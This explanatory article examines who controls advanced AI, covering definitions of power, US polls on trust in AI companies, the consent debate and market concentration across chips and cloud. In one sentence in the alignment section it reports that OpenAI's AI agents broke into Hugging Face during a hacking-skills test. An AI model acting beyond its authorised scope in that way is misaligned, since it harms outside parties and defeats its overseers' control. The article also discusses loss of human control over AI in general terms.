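# Who controls advanced AI: public concern and the debate over concentrated power in the AI industry

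## What does it mean for a few people to control AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software for work that would otherwise require human thought, such as writing, programming, analysing data or planning. Companies build today's systems by training a model on huge quantities of text, images and other data. A model is a very large mathematical function, and during training a computer adjusts the numbers in it until the output is useful. Few organisations can afford this. A new version of a leading model costs billions of dollars in total, according to the computer scientist Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, and the universities that made many of the founding discoveries can barely get access to the resulting systems.

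A handful of private companies do most of the leading work on AI, and the people who run them say the technology could remake the economy and society. The debate over concentrated power in AI is about whether this gives those companies, or the few people in charge of them, too much say over everyone else. Part of the trouble is that people in the debate use "control" to mean several different things.

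### The companies and their leaders

Most accounts of the industry, including The Economist's *Could AI’s leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?*, name Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk.

Altman has run OpenAI since 2019. The company released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and more than 900 million people now use it every week. OpenAI's valuation reached $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to HotNews.ro's *Confesiunea rară a lui Sam Altman*. Musk helped found OpenAI, fell out with his co-founders, and later sued the company.

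Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. The preceding share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Its market value that day was about $2 trillion. Amodei and his six co-founders together own roughly 10 percent of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

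Hassabis, a Nobel prize-winning scientist, leads Google DeepMind, Google's AI arm. Zuckerberg runs Meta, which owns Facebook and created the West's most popular family of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and change them. Musk runs xAI, the maker of the Grok models, as well as the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026. According to The Economist, Meta was still spending enormous sums to catch up with the "frontier" AI companies, those that train the most capable models of their time.

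All five companies need compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Nvidia sells most of the chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out data centres. These suppliers are also investors. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of large technology companies, named Microsoft as OpenAI's backer and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Microsoft and Nvidia have since bought shares in Anthropic too, through a private sale alongside its listing. Google took part in the same sale, so it is Anthropic's rival, supplier and part-owner.

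### Power, and two kinds of control

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, the AI governance researchers Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. They borrowed the idea from the early twentieth-century German sociologist Max Weber, who described power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance".

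Weber's definition leaves out much of what people mean when they call somebody powerful. Money, fame and a job title are at most means to power in his sense. The definition also concerns what someone could do, so a person may hold great power and never use it. Power is tested only when others object, so a chief executive whose staff, directors and investors happen to like every plan has not yet shown any power over them.

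Formal control, the legal right to decide, can differ from actual control, the ability to get one's way in practice. The standard example is OpenAI, whose board had the right to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. He soon got his job back, and a purge of the board followed. The directors had formal control throughout but could not enforce their decision. This one episode does not prove that Altman would win the next fight, since The Economist still describes him as running the company at the board's pleasure.

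### Three claims

People who complain that a few people control AI may be making any of these claims:

- A few firms hold the market.
- A few individuals command those firms.
- A few people could come to rule everyone else.

Some writers distinguish the power of AI companies from the power of a few individuals within them. Renta (2025), in *Who Will Control AI?*, an article for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, treats the monopoly power of companies such as Meta, Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent) as one threat and the concentration of that power in a few individuals as another. Others mix the two. The Economist opens by saying that the five AI leaders "hold the fate of Western civilisation in their hands", which is a claim about who rules, but most of the article's evidence is about companies and their bosses, and it points against that claim.

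That evidence is a ranking of tycoons by the newspaper's staff, who picked the five people most responsible for controlling, distributing and popularising each of 11 waves of technology in America over the past 150 years, from railways to the internet. They scored each tycoon on his companies' peak revenue, employment and market value, his personal wealth, and their own judgement of how far he controlled the business, all relative to the economy or population of the time. Henry Ford came first. Musk came eighth and Zuckerberg eleventh, but mainly for cars, rockets and social media rather than AI. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, whose standing depends more directly on AI, all ranked in the bottom half.

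Their position shows how a few firms can hold a market without any individual commanding them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all among the handful at the frontier. Yet Altman answers to a board, Amodei owns only a small part of the company he co-founded, and Hassabis is not even the most senior person at his. (A small stake does not settle the matter, since some shares carry far more votes than others.)

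Ford, by contrast, plainly controlled his company but did not rule the country. His family owned the whole business after he bought out the minority shareholders in 1919. More than 40 percent of the cars on American roads in 1917 were Model Ts, and in 1925 the company employed about 0.15 percent of the country's population. Ford was still subject to Congress and the courts. In 1911 the Supreme Court had ordered another dominant company, Standard Oil, which John D. Rockefeller founded, to be broken up into 34 independent firms. The banker John Pierpont Morgan perhaps came closer to ruling. During the panic of 1907 he personally did the job of a central bank. Six years later Congress created a central bank, partly so that the country would not have to depend on a private banker again.

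The ranking is a weak guide to the future, though. The newspaper calls it a best estimate because data on the early tycoons are poor, and the ranking compares men at their peak with men who may be far from theirs. Counting employees as a sign of power is a deeper problem. AI companies score low partly because they need so few people, but a workforce is also a check on whoever runs it, since workers can refuse, leave or strike. If AI lets a small group accomplish a lot without many employees, the small workforce that lowers Altman's score could be a source of power.

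Each claim needs different evidence. Sales and chip shipments help show who holds the market, while company charters, share classes and boards help show who controls the firms. The claim about rule has no existing example to support it, so it has to rest on arguments about what AI might make possible.

### Extreme power concentration, and the AI it would take

Researchers use the term "extreme power concentration" for a situation in which a very small group makes the decisions that matter and no one can check it. Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for the version that AI would bring about: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire the power, the group uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that grew rich on AI but lost its lead to a rival ten years later would meet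 at most the first condition.

In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar defines the term as a situation in which a few people end up with the power to make all of the important decisions about the future. She expects such a situation to be very hard to undo, but her definition does not require it to be. A clique that ruled the world for twenty years and then fell would therefore meet her definition, but probably not Stead and Hobbs's.

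Both standards are hard to meet. Even a successful coup would not meet Hadshar's on its own, because no single institution, including the most powerful government, makes all of the important decisions today. She points out that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company as much as 1 percent. Walmart, which has the largest revenue of any company, takes in about $680 billion a year, equal to about 0.6 percent of the $110 trillion world economy. Even that overstates its share, because its revenue includes what it pays for its goods, which GDP does not count twice. These figures show how far the present is from rule by a few, though power is still unequal. By the same article's count, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections.

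Most accounts of how anyone could cover that distance rely on AI doing work for which rulers and companies have always needed other people. They concern systems more capable than today's, and three terms for such systems recur:

- Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term describes effects, so a system could qualify while still being bad at many things.
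- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Companies and researchers define it differently, and one firm's announcement of AGI may not meet another's standard.
- Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

Small differences in wording matter a great deal here. Hadshar cites a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The same researchers gave even odds only by 2116 when asked when machines could take over every occupation. Expectations have changed since that survey, but a 69-year gap between answers to nearly the same question is a reason to be wary of any forecast that leaves its terms vague.

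### AI in the wrong hands, and AI in no one's

The danger of a few people controlling AI is different from the danger of nobody controlling it. Altman described both in a podcast interview covered in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*. He said people could cede control of the future to systems far more capable than they are, or one person, company or country could become much too powerful relative to the rest. He repeated both concerns in a post of 14 September 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Amodei also treated misuse and loss of control as separate risks in his message on the day of Anthropic's listing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

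The difference depends on alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably do what its makers intend. If alignment fails, the system may act against everyone's wishes, including its owners'. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* cites this incident in discussing risks that do not start with a malicious person. If alignment succeeds, the system obeys whoever can give it orders, so it matters who that is. Progress on alignment could therefore reduce the danger of AI acting against everyone's wishes but increase the danger of a few people controlling it.

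The distinction is not sharp. Hadshar expects many scenarios to involve some of both, and notes that would-be rulers might hold back if they feared that their own AI would turn on them. *People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November 2026 essay by Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI itself, argues that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. If that is right, a person in charge of a superintelligence might have little more than formal control of it.

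### Two complaints

One objection to control by a few people is that the outcome could be terrible. Hadshar's example is the Khmer Rouge, a small group with unchecked power that murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. She argues that people willing to seize power may be worse than average, and that even well-meaning rulers would have little reason to keep serving others once their position was secure. She admits that these arguments feel more brittle than the intuition that a few people shouldn't control the future.

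The other objection is that no one was asked. If a small group ruled permanently but kindly, and kept everyone well fed and safe, the first objection would no longer apply. The second would still hold for people who think having a say matters in itself, but not for those who value it only as protection against tyranny.

The complaint about consent also doesn't depend on a forecast, because it concerns what AI companies are already doing. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses them of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. Nor does the complaint depend on anyone having planned to concentrate power. Konwinski thinks the incentives of a few organisations and individuals are enough to push the industry in that direction. Amodei has described his own position similarly. In an interview reported in Angelo (2026), *Anthropic CEO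 Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, he called himself "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that came about "almost overnight, almost by accident".

Altman told an interviewer in August 2026 that he, too, worries about a future in which a handful of companies or people control AI and nobody else has a say (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). The leaders of his company, OpenAI, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that people around the world should democratically set the bounds for AI systems, but conceded that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman again called for key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes rather than by AI companies alone, but he did not describe those processes.

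## What worries the public about who controls AI?

Some AI leaders promise to let the public decide, but most of the public distrusts them. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 percent trusted them a lot.

Distrust only roughly indicates what people fear, though. One person may distrust Altman because she expects him to rule the world, another because she expects him to put her out of work. Polls about power address the question more directly, but most ask about "Big Tech" or "tech companies", and respondents may be thinking of Facebook or Amazon.

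### Is Big Tech too powerful?

In a June 2026 poll, 52 percent of American voters called Big Tech the greater threat to the country's future and 47 percent chose big government, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. In 2019, 35 percent had chosen Big Tech and 58 percent big government.

The 5-point lead could easily be luck. Fox gives a margin of error of 3 points for its sample of 1,002, but that margin applies to a single percentage. A lead is the gap between two percentages, and a voter who switches from one answer to the other changes both, so the margin on the lead is about twice as wide:

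1.96 × √[(0.52 + 0.47 − 0.05²) ÷ 1,002] ≈ 0.06, or 6 points

The true figure could plausibly be anything from an 11-point lead for Big Tech to a 1-point lead for government. The change since 2019 is much more certain. Government led by 23 points then, so the gap has moved by 28 points, and the margin on that movement is only 8 or 9 points if the earlier sample was about as large. (This doesn't mean that 28 percent of voters changed their minds. Big Tech gained 17 points and government lost 11.)

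It is harder to tell whether AI caused the change. Chris Anderson, the Democrat on the bipartisan team that runs the Fox poll, thinks it did. He says voters are reconsidering where power lies as AI enters daily life. But the question, as Fox reported it, did not mention AI. Trump was president both times, so a change of president can't explain the shift, but his alliance with several tech billionaires was new and may have moved some voters.

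Gallup's figures fit Anderson's explanation fairly well. Văn Hóa's *Người Mỹ lo ngại về những tác động* reports that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in large technology companies was 24 percent in 2020 and later 32 percent, then jumped to 41 percent within a year. The same article describes another poll in which 69 percent distrusted companies such as Google and Amazon to act in their customers' interests. The same share distrusted AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so perhaps people don't distinguish much between the two groups.

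The Little Tech Association asked about power more directly in a poll conducted by YouGov. Seventy-one percent of respondents said that Big Tech companies and their chief executives have too much power, and 2 percent said too little, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power*. The association represents about 200 technology companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator and the review site Yelp, and campaigns for limits on the power of the largest firms.

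The Little Tech Association wanted this answer, but Pew Research Center, which had no such interest, got a similar one. *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports that 69 percent of adults think social media companies have too much power and influence in politics. Pew's *How did the midterm polls perform?* (2026) adds that Republicans and Democrats agreed in roughly equal numbers. Pew's question was narrower, and OpenAI and Anthropic are not social media companies. Still, the similar result makes it less likely that the Little Tech Association got its answer through slanted wording.

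Slanted wording is a bigger problem in a September poll covered by the news site Semafor (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). Voters of both parties said the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had targeted during his failed run for Congress. Few people would choose billionaires over themselves, so the answer shows little about which decisions voters want to make or how they want to make them. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about.

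CBS News (2026) gave people a list of possible reasons why companies encourage the use of AI. Large majorities said companies do so to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities also chose benevolent reasons, such as advancing science and medicine. The question covered only companies' motives, so it doesn't show whether people expect companies to gain the power they seek.

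### Nobody else is trusted much either

People who distrust AI companies don't necessarily want someone else to control AI. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) found that in November, 33 percent of Americans were confident that tech leaders would act in the public's best interests. Confidence in elected officials was effectively the same, at 32 percent, according to *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026), so the Pew report is slightly wrong to describe confidence in tech leaders as lower than in the other groups surveyed. Confidence was higher in business leaders in general (38 percent), journalists (52 percent) and the military (75 percent).

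Polls about AI in particular also suggest broad distrust of institutions. In the Little Tech Association's poll, fewer than one in five trusted Big Tech to manage the development of AI, but nearly half trusted none of the institutions listed, which included Congress, the Trump administration and small businesses. In an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 49 percent said they trusted neither party to handle AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

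Americans nevertheless want rules. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, most people also wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting such standards. Yet two-thirds told CBS News that government policy probably or certainly won't ensure the appropriate use of AI.

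The polls on power and trust differed in whom they questioned and who paid for them:

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | People questioned | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motives of AI companies (CBS News) | 13–15 May | 2,064 adults | The broadcaster |
| Big Tech or big government (Fox News) | 12–15 June | 1,002 registered voters | The broadcaster |
| Social media companies' political power (St. Aubin) | 22–28 June | Adults | Pew and the Knight Foundation |
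| Big Tech's power (Axios) | 6–13 July | 1,275 adults | Little Tech Association |
| Public or billionaires (Gold) | September | 1,502 registered voters | Alex Bores's organisation |
| Confidence in tech leaders (Pew Research Center) | 16–23 November | 1,754 adults | Pew |

All six covered only the United States, where the leading Western AI companies are based. People elsewhere will live with the same products but can't vote in American elections, so their worries about power could well differ.

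### Power compared with jobs, bills and safety

Worry about jobs is at least as common as worry about power. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79 percent expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 70 percent expected fewer job opportunities. However, only 30 percent of people with jobs worried that AI would make their own jobs obsolete.

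In Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults, 65 percent opposed building a data centre in their community, and 72 percent of those opponents cited electricity costs as a reason. That is about 47 percent of all adults polled. But Quinnipiac offered opponents only electricity, water and noise as reasons, so they could not cite dislike of the company that would own the data centre.

Safety is the other big worry. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 73 percent feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. In October, about eight in ten people told The Associated Press and the research centre NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. "Human control"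 could mean control by voters or by Altman. One truck driver mentioned the killer robots in the film *Terminator* to The Associated Press.

The October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post makes it easier to compare worries, because it put several of them to 2,545 adults in the same form. These are the shares who saw a high risk of each:

- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73 percent
- AI eliminating many jobs: 65 percent
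- People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62 percent
- Rising economic inequality: 54 percent
- Human extinction: 33 percent

The risks that ABC News reported did not include control of AI by a few companies or people. The nearest was inequality, which came fourth. Another, the loss of people's ability to decide for themselves, concerns dependence on AI tools rather than who controls them, and could happen even if thousands of small firms made the tools.

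When Fox News asked voters about AI and let them answer in their own words, 14 percent called it innovative or helpful and another 14 percent called it a bad idea. Ten percent said they were afraid of it or found it dangerous, 5 percent mentioned jobs and 3 percent mentioned the potential for abuse. No category of answers concerned who owns or controls AI. The results suggest that most people don't readily think of jobs or control when asked about AI. They may still care about who holds power over it, since most Americans predict job losses when a pollster raises the subject, even though few mentioned jobs here.

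A Quinnipiac poll in September came closer to separating fear of people from fear of AI itself. In it, 52 percent said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. The larger group presumably includes people worried about criminals, terrorists and foreign governments as well as those worried about AI companies.

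In the same Fox poll, 79 percent of voters said that they control technology, and 20 percent said that technology controls them. The figures were the same nearly 30 years ago, before smartphones and social media, so the question probably measures how people feel about using their own devices. A voter can feel in control of her phone and still think that its maker has too much power. But the result is evidence against the claim that ordinary people already feel helpless before technology.

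The belief that tech companies are too powerful is widespread but probably shallow. About seven in ten Americans agree with it when asked, roughly as many as worry about jobs, but they seldom raise it themselves, and AI as a whole ranks low among their political concerns.

### Is opposition to AI really about oligarchy?

These polls may undercount the worry about power. In *AI, ‘Populism’ and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La*, published on the political news site Talking Points Memo, the site's founder, Josh Marshall, wondered how much of the hostility to AI is "anti-oligarchic sentiment", meaning resentment of rule by a rich few. A very small number of people make the decisions behind the AI boom, and he thought AI had become a symbol of a society in which "tech lords" make all the big decisions for their own benefit. If he is right, a woman who complains about her electricity bill may also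 resent paying for a data centre that a billionaire wanted and she didn't.

Marshall was surprised to notice that people of all ages and political persuasions disliked AI. In explaining why, he warned that an argument that makes logical sense has "a highly uncertain relationship to popular sentiment".

The later polls only partly support him. His reading would explain why Republicans and Democrats agree that social media companies are too powerful. It fits less well with the ABC News poll, in which 66 percent of Democrats but only 36 percent of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality. If resentment of the rich drove most opposition to AI, the parties should be closer together on that question. Richer and poorer people gave similar answers to it. Some Republicans may think tech companies have too much power for reasons unrelated to wealth.

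Common Dreams' *Why US Voters of All Political Stripes Loath the Big Tech Billionaires* is less cautious than Marshall, declaring that "America hates the billionaire barons of Big Tech". It lists many favours exchanged between billionaires and Trump, which might explain such hatred but don't measure it. Sakla (2025), in *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg*, reports a Pew survey in which two-thirds of adults had an unfavourable view of Zuckerberg and 54 percent had an unfavourable view of Musk. Neither man owes his fame mainly to AI, and Musk was then working for the Trump administration, so these figures don't show what people think of AI's leaders as a group.

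### "No one voted for this"

People who agree on little else share the complaint that nobody consented to AI. In September 2026, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders headlined a forum in Washington with Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser on the far right. Sanders said the public "has had virtually no input into the AI revolution", according to Common Dreams. He said a handful of the world's richest people had made nearly all the decisions, and that Congress had neglected the issue under both parties.

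António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, told a summit in Delhi that the future of AI should not depend on a few countries or on "the whims of a few billionaires". If he is right about the countries, a more active US Congress would solve only part of the problem, because most people affected by AI don't vote in US elections.

Daily Maverick columnist Steven Boykey Sidley quoted the technology critic Tristan Harris as saying that six people are "determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". Harris claimed that the top AI leaders see an 80 percent chance of utopia and a 20 percent chance that everyone dies, and are willing to take the bet. The claim is hard to check because he named none of these leaders. But The Straits Times noted that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, has publicly put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade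 at more than 10 percent.

Much of the complaint's force comes from risk. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient, however good the odds, because the surgeon has no right to risk that patient's life. Harris in effect accuses AI companies of risking everyone's lives without their consent.

Others object that AI companies decided to build the technology before the public had a say. Torres accuses the companies of talking about respect for democracy while acting unilaterally. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that, for a technology as transformative as Amodei expects, a legitimate process "would start with deciding whether to build it in the first place". It says Amodei has already made that decision for everyone else and offers the public at most some influence over the details.

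Amodei concedes a good deal of this. When Anderson Cooper of the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." (Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) dates the interview to November 2026, but Smart (2026), in *Dario Amodei Admits No One Elected Him. Now What's the Fix?*, was already discussing it in February and places it in November 2025.)

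On 25 November 2026, Anthropic's CEO also denied wanting to hand human decisions over to AI. Nash's *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to 'Surrender Human Free Will'* quotes his statement that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. NDTV's *Surrendering Human Control To AI?* reports that he opposes AI that governs people, but distinguishes it from AI that does particular jobs, such as driving cars or designing drugs. His critics at Obsolete replied that none of this addresses their objection, because a company can support democratic government of AI and still have decided alone that powerful AI will exist.

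Obsolete also claims that people would not vote for the project "if given the chance". That depends on what they are asked to vote on. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. But far fewer want to stop AI development altogether. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30 percent would halt work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. The evidence suggests that voters would reject superintelligence, at least for now, but accept slower AI development.

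### Does using AI count as consent?

Townhall, a conservative website, argues that people vote on AI every day by choosing whether to use it. It calls the free market "a different form of democracy" and says that people's actions often contradict their stated opinions. In the Little Tech Association's poll, 72 percent of respondents had used AI in the past three months, and most of those described the experience as positive.

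The contradiction that Townhall sees may not be real. In the October ABC News poll, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, while 57 percent said it was bad for society. Someone can sincerely give both answers, just as a commuter can drive to work every day and wish the city had fewer cars. Using a product shows that someone finds it worth the price, but not that she would want everyone to use it.

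People who buy AI products also can't consent on behalf of those who don't. In the Fox poll, 32 percent of voters said they never used AI and another 21 percent said they rarely did, but an AI system that replaced their jobs or raised their electricity bills would still affect them. Someone can easily refuse to use ChatGPT but couldn't avoid living in a world that contains superintelligence. No company sells superintelligence yet, so paying for current AI products can hardly count as approving it.

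Townhall argues more convincingly that competition protects people against tyranny in business. A company is less free to ignore its customers when they can go elsewhere, so this protection depends on how many companies can supply the most capable AI.

### What legislatures can do

Townhall also points out that the United States is a republic, where citizens elect representatives to decide questions for them rather than voting on each one. Those representatives could restrict AI at any time, and if they choose not to, that is arguably the public's decision too.

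This is the best reply to Sanders, who belongs to the legislature he accuses of sleeping. In The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, researchers at the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how people talk about public issues, similarly argue that AI is a product made by companies that lawmakers can regulate. They say that describing it as unstoppable persuades people to give up. One of their examples of this language comes from Senator Chris Van Hollen, who supports strict rules but compared the Senate to a glacier beside a rushing stream.

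In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes nearly the same comparison as Van Hollen, likening political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If the comparison is fair, Congress may have the right to decide about AI but never use it in time. The comparison also suits a company that wants to keep deciding for itself. In a podcast interview that Obsolete quotes, Amodei said that representative government might one day have input into the principles that guide Claude, but that he wouldn't do this now "because the legislative process is so slow".

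Industry spending is another reason to doubt that Congress represents the public on AI. The industry's lobby has spent tens of millions of dollars shaping the debate in Congress and funding campaigns, according to Common Dreams. But spending doesn't guarantee election wins. According to The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally which AI risks*, Musk put almost half a billion dollars into Republican campaigns in 2026, and the Democrats won sizeable majorities in both chambers of Congress.

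The article treats that victory as a mandate for stronger oversight of AI. Several winning candidates did campaign for such oversight. Abdul El-Sayed, for instance, won a Senate seat after calling for an agency to evaluate leading models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. But the article also attributes the victory to the cost of living, the war in Iran and corruption. Voters ranked AI last of 13 issues in September, so it was probably not the main reason for their votes in November. Trump, who opposes slowing AI down, can still veto bills the new Congress passes.

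So legislatures can address the complaint about consent, at least within their own countries, but Congress has barely begun to. Two-thirds of Americans in the ABC News poll, including 54 percent of Republicans, said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

### Inventions nobody voted on

No country held a referendum on electricity or the car before allowing them. Townhall argues that this was fortunate, because a society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing. Most people, it argues, can't imagine much beyond what already exists, and fear tends to outweigh everything else.

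One answer is that the lack of a vote may have been a mistake in the past too. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who held that choices about technology shape public life much as laws do. Winner also warned that once a technology is entrenched, people treat its demands as facts of life and dismiss objectors as "dreamers and fools". If he is right, the public has the most influence over a technology before it spreads, which is also when people know least about its effects.

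Another answer is that societies did vote on inventions, but later and indirectly, through laws on matters such as poisons and working conditions. Sidley doubts this will work for AI. He argues that governments could act against those older harms because they were fairly easy to measure, whereas nobody may be able to trace how a chatbot nudged millions of people towards an opinion. He may be too pessimistic, since hacking and job losses are easier to measure than influence.

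The reply from history depends on how closely AI resembles earlier inventions. If AI turns out to be like electricity, with large effects that spread slowly enough for lawmakers to correct the worst of them, then requiring a vote beforehand would hold it to a stricter standard than any earlier invention. If it could kill everyone, as some of the people building it say, there may be no chance to correct mistakes afterward. AI companies can't easily make this argument to voters while telling investors that AI will transform the world like nothing before it.

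A referendum would still be impractical. Sidley wants a public vote but admits he has "no idea" what the question would be. He also acknowledges the usual objections, including poorly informed voters and competition from China. A vote on "AI" would cover everything from spell-checkers to superintelligence, and a national vote could not bind developers in other countries.

### When companies ask the public

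Some companies have tried to consult the public. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, the written principles meant to guide the model's behavior. The participants had more influence than customers usually have over a product, because they were deciding on an AI system's values, a subject on which its makers have no special authority.

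The participants could suggest how Claude should behave but had no say over whether Anthropic should build it or a more powerful successor. Obsolete, which describes the exercise as little more than "market research", complains that Anthropic alone decided whether and how to use their proposals. The company would not have been obliged to end the project even if all the participants had wanted it to.

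The participants had no power over Anthropic in Weber's sense, and a larger group would not have changed this. A thousand well-chosen people are enough to estimate what Americans think to within about 3 percentage points, but an accurate estimate of public opinion does not give the public power to enforce it.

Amodei has sometimes supported more than consultation. When a CBS reporter asked him in September 2026 whether he would hand the technology over to the government, he said a single government could abuse it just as easily as a single company. He preferred some kind of oversight or "joint governance" by several democratically elected governments, which he said would take years to set up. He wasn't sure about handing over the company.

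## How concentrated is the AI industry?

In some parts of the AI industry customers have plenty of choice, while in others one company supplies nearly everyone.

### Putting a number on it

Competition authorities measure market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). It is the sum of every firm's squared market share, in percent:

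HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of firms' market shares, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and a market of many tiny firms scores close to 0. If four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Splitting the largest firm into equal halves replaces its 1,600 with 400 + 400, which lowers the index by 800 points to 2,200. Splitting the smallest firm instead would lower it by only 50, because squaring gives large firms extra weight.

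Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 before the split and 4.5 after it.

US agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Their 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500. With equal market shares, which give the lowest possible score, five firms score 2,000 and six score 1,667, so any market with fewer than six firms is above the current threshold. The agencies use the threshold when they review mergers, and a company doesn't break the law just by operating in a market above it.

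### From chips to chatbots

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu (2026) applied the index to each step in AI production. For newer market shares, The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) covers contract chipmaking, Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) covers cloud computing, and 서's *삼성전자, HBM 점유율 33%로 '껑충'…SK하이닉스와 격차 좁혔다* covers the fast memory that sits beside AI chips.

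| Layer | Leading shares | Index | Source of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia 86% | At least 7,400 | Akimitsu |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | ASML 100% | 10,000 | Akimitsu |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | About 5,350 | The Tribune |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC 90% | 8,100 | Akimitsu |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | About 3,900 | 서 |
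| Cloud computing | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | About 1,350 | Haranas |
| Use of AI models on OpenRouter | Largest provider 19% | About 1,150 | Akimitsu |

Akimitsu calculated the indices for printing machines, packaging and models. The others come from squaring the reported shares.

Nvidia's 86 percent may overstate its lead. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, reports that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of over 13 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by the end of 2025. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates sales by all chip designers at about 20 million H100 equivalents, which would give Nvidia about two-thirds of the computing power sold. Google accounts for part of the gap. Epoch found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025 because it designs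 its own chips. But even a two-thirds share would add over 4,200 points to the index.

Nvidia's profits are more direct evidence of its market power. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Its gross margin was 74.8 percent, so it kept about three-quarters of its revenue after the direct cost of its products. Few companies could charge so much more than their costs if customers had a good alternative.

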